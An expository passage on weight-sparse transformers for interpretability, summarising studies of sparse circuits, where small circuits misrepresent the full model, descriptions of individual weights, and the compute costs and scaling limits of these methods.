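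A unit with three incoming weights is easier to name than one with thousands, and it has less room for superposition. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that the main advantage of weight sparsity is certainty that the model has few interactions and no interference weights between unrelated features.

Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it while everything else was held at its average output. At any given level of performance, these circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many nonzero weights as those in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

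One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the model, one hidden unit becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

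The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each node is a hidden unit or a channel that carries numbers between layers. The main components have only 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so an auditor could inspect all their other connections too.

Reading another circuit allowed the researchers to predict an error. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and the threshold is 0.15. Two brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. Two among 20 give 0.1, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists did cause this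 error, both in the circuit and in the complete model. Dense models of similar ability made it too.

This circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six main channels had 283 edges to the rest of the model, and other components that the researchers left out of their description had another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

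### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

A circuit can be small and easy to read without matching what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment with models trained on short stories, and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The circuit search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned such a rule. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

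Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun whose gender is opposite to that of the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in those sentences, so it must have used a better method.

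Some nodes also changed their meaning when the search removed the others. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori set the removed parts to zero and suspects that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. Drori's circuits needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name. An auditor should test a circuit on cases that the search did not use and check that its nodes behave the same way in the full model.

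### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They ask whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters across ordinary text. Their test works as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's next-word predictions change at each position.
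2. Show a language model the passages with the largest changes, which together account for 90% of the total.
3. Have it write 100 candidate descriptions, each as a small program that answers yes or no at every position. Discard any that answer yes at more than half of the positions.
4. Restore the weight only where the program answers yes, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. Then restore it only where the program answers no.
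5. Keep the best description and test it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only at the "yes" positions lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovering 90% of the increase. Restoring it only at the "no" positions lowers the loss to 2.3409, recovering 10%. The score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second, here 0.9, and a description passes if it scores at least 0.75. The second measurement detects descriptions that miss many positions where the weight matters.

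Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to weights into and out of hidden units in four models. Their strictest count includes a weight only if its description passes reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
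| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of describable weights about sixfold. The percentages depend on which language model writes the descriptions, and varied by up to about 30 points on a less strict count, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

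One hidden unit in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. In the test, each weight had its own description, and several of these specified numbers with one, two or three digits. Reading the descriptions is close to reading the lender's unit one weight at a time, and they include much of the detail that the label "detects numbers" leaves out.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model. Some of these may have a clear role that a short program can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Even a description that passes predicts only when a weight matters, whereas the auditor also knew what the weight on late payments contributed to the lender's calculation.

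### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the strongest dense ones. Larger sparse models had a better balance of ability and readability, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, compared with about 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described both the size limit and the computing needed for training as unsolved problems.

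Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained larger models, with 416 million weights, but only to predict steps in simple logical proofs. At 90% sparsity, the highest they used, about 42 million weights remained. When they compared circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one, the connections sometimes overlapped little more than random selections would. The most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, until the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. An auditor who reports that two models share a circuit therefore has to explain how they compared the circuits.

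Removing weights after training would take less compute, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning an image model this way made its circuits larger.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained model but replaces a dense weight matrix W with a product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. This adds a layer of linear units between the old inputs and outputs, and each new unit has only a few connections on either side. The resulting circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to have the same effect on a task, and the method used less than 1% as much data as transcoders did.

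Yan and colleagues applied this to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. They also applied it to all 48 attention and hidden-unit matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 Small at once, after some retraining. This is a much larger scale than Gao and colleagues' models. But many different products can approximate the same matrix, and the search for a sparse one may not find the best. Having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to inspect, but it does not establish that each new unit has a meaning.

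Another approach limits how many units are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer could be active at a time. A language model described 100 of the units and then used the descriptions to predict whether each unit would be active in new passages. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many hidden units as the dense model.

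Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each dense unit combined about 150 of the sparse units.
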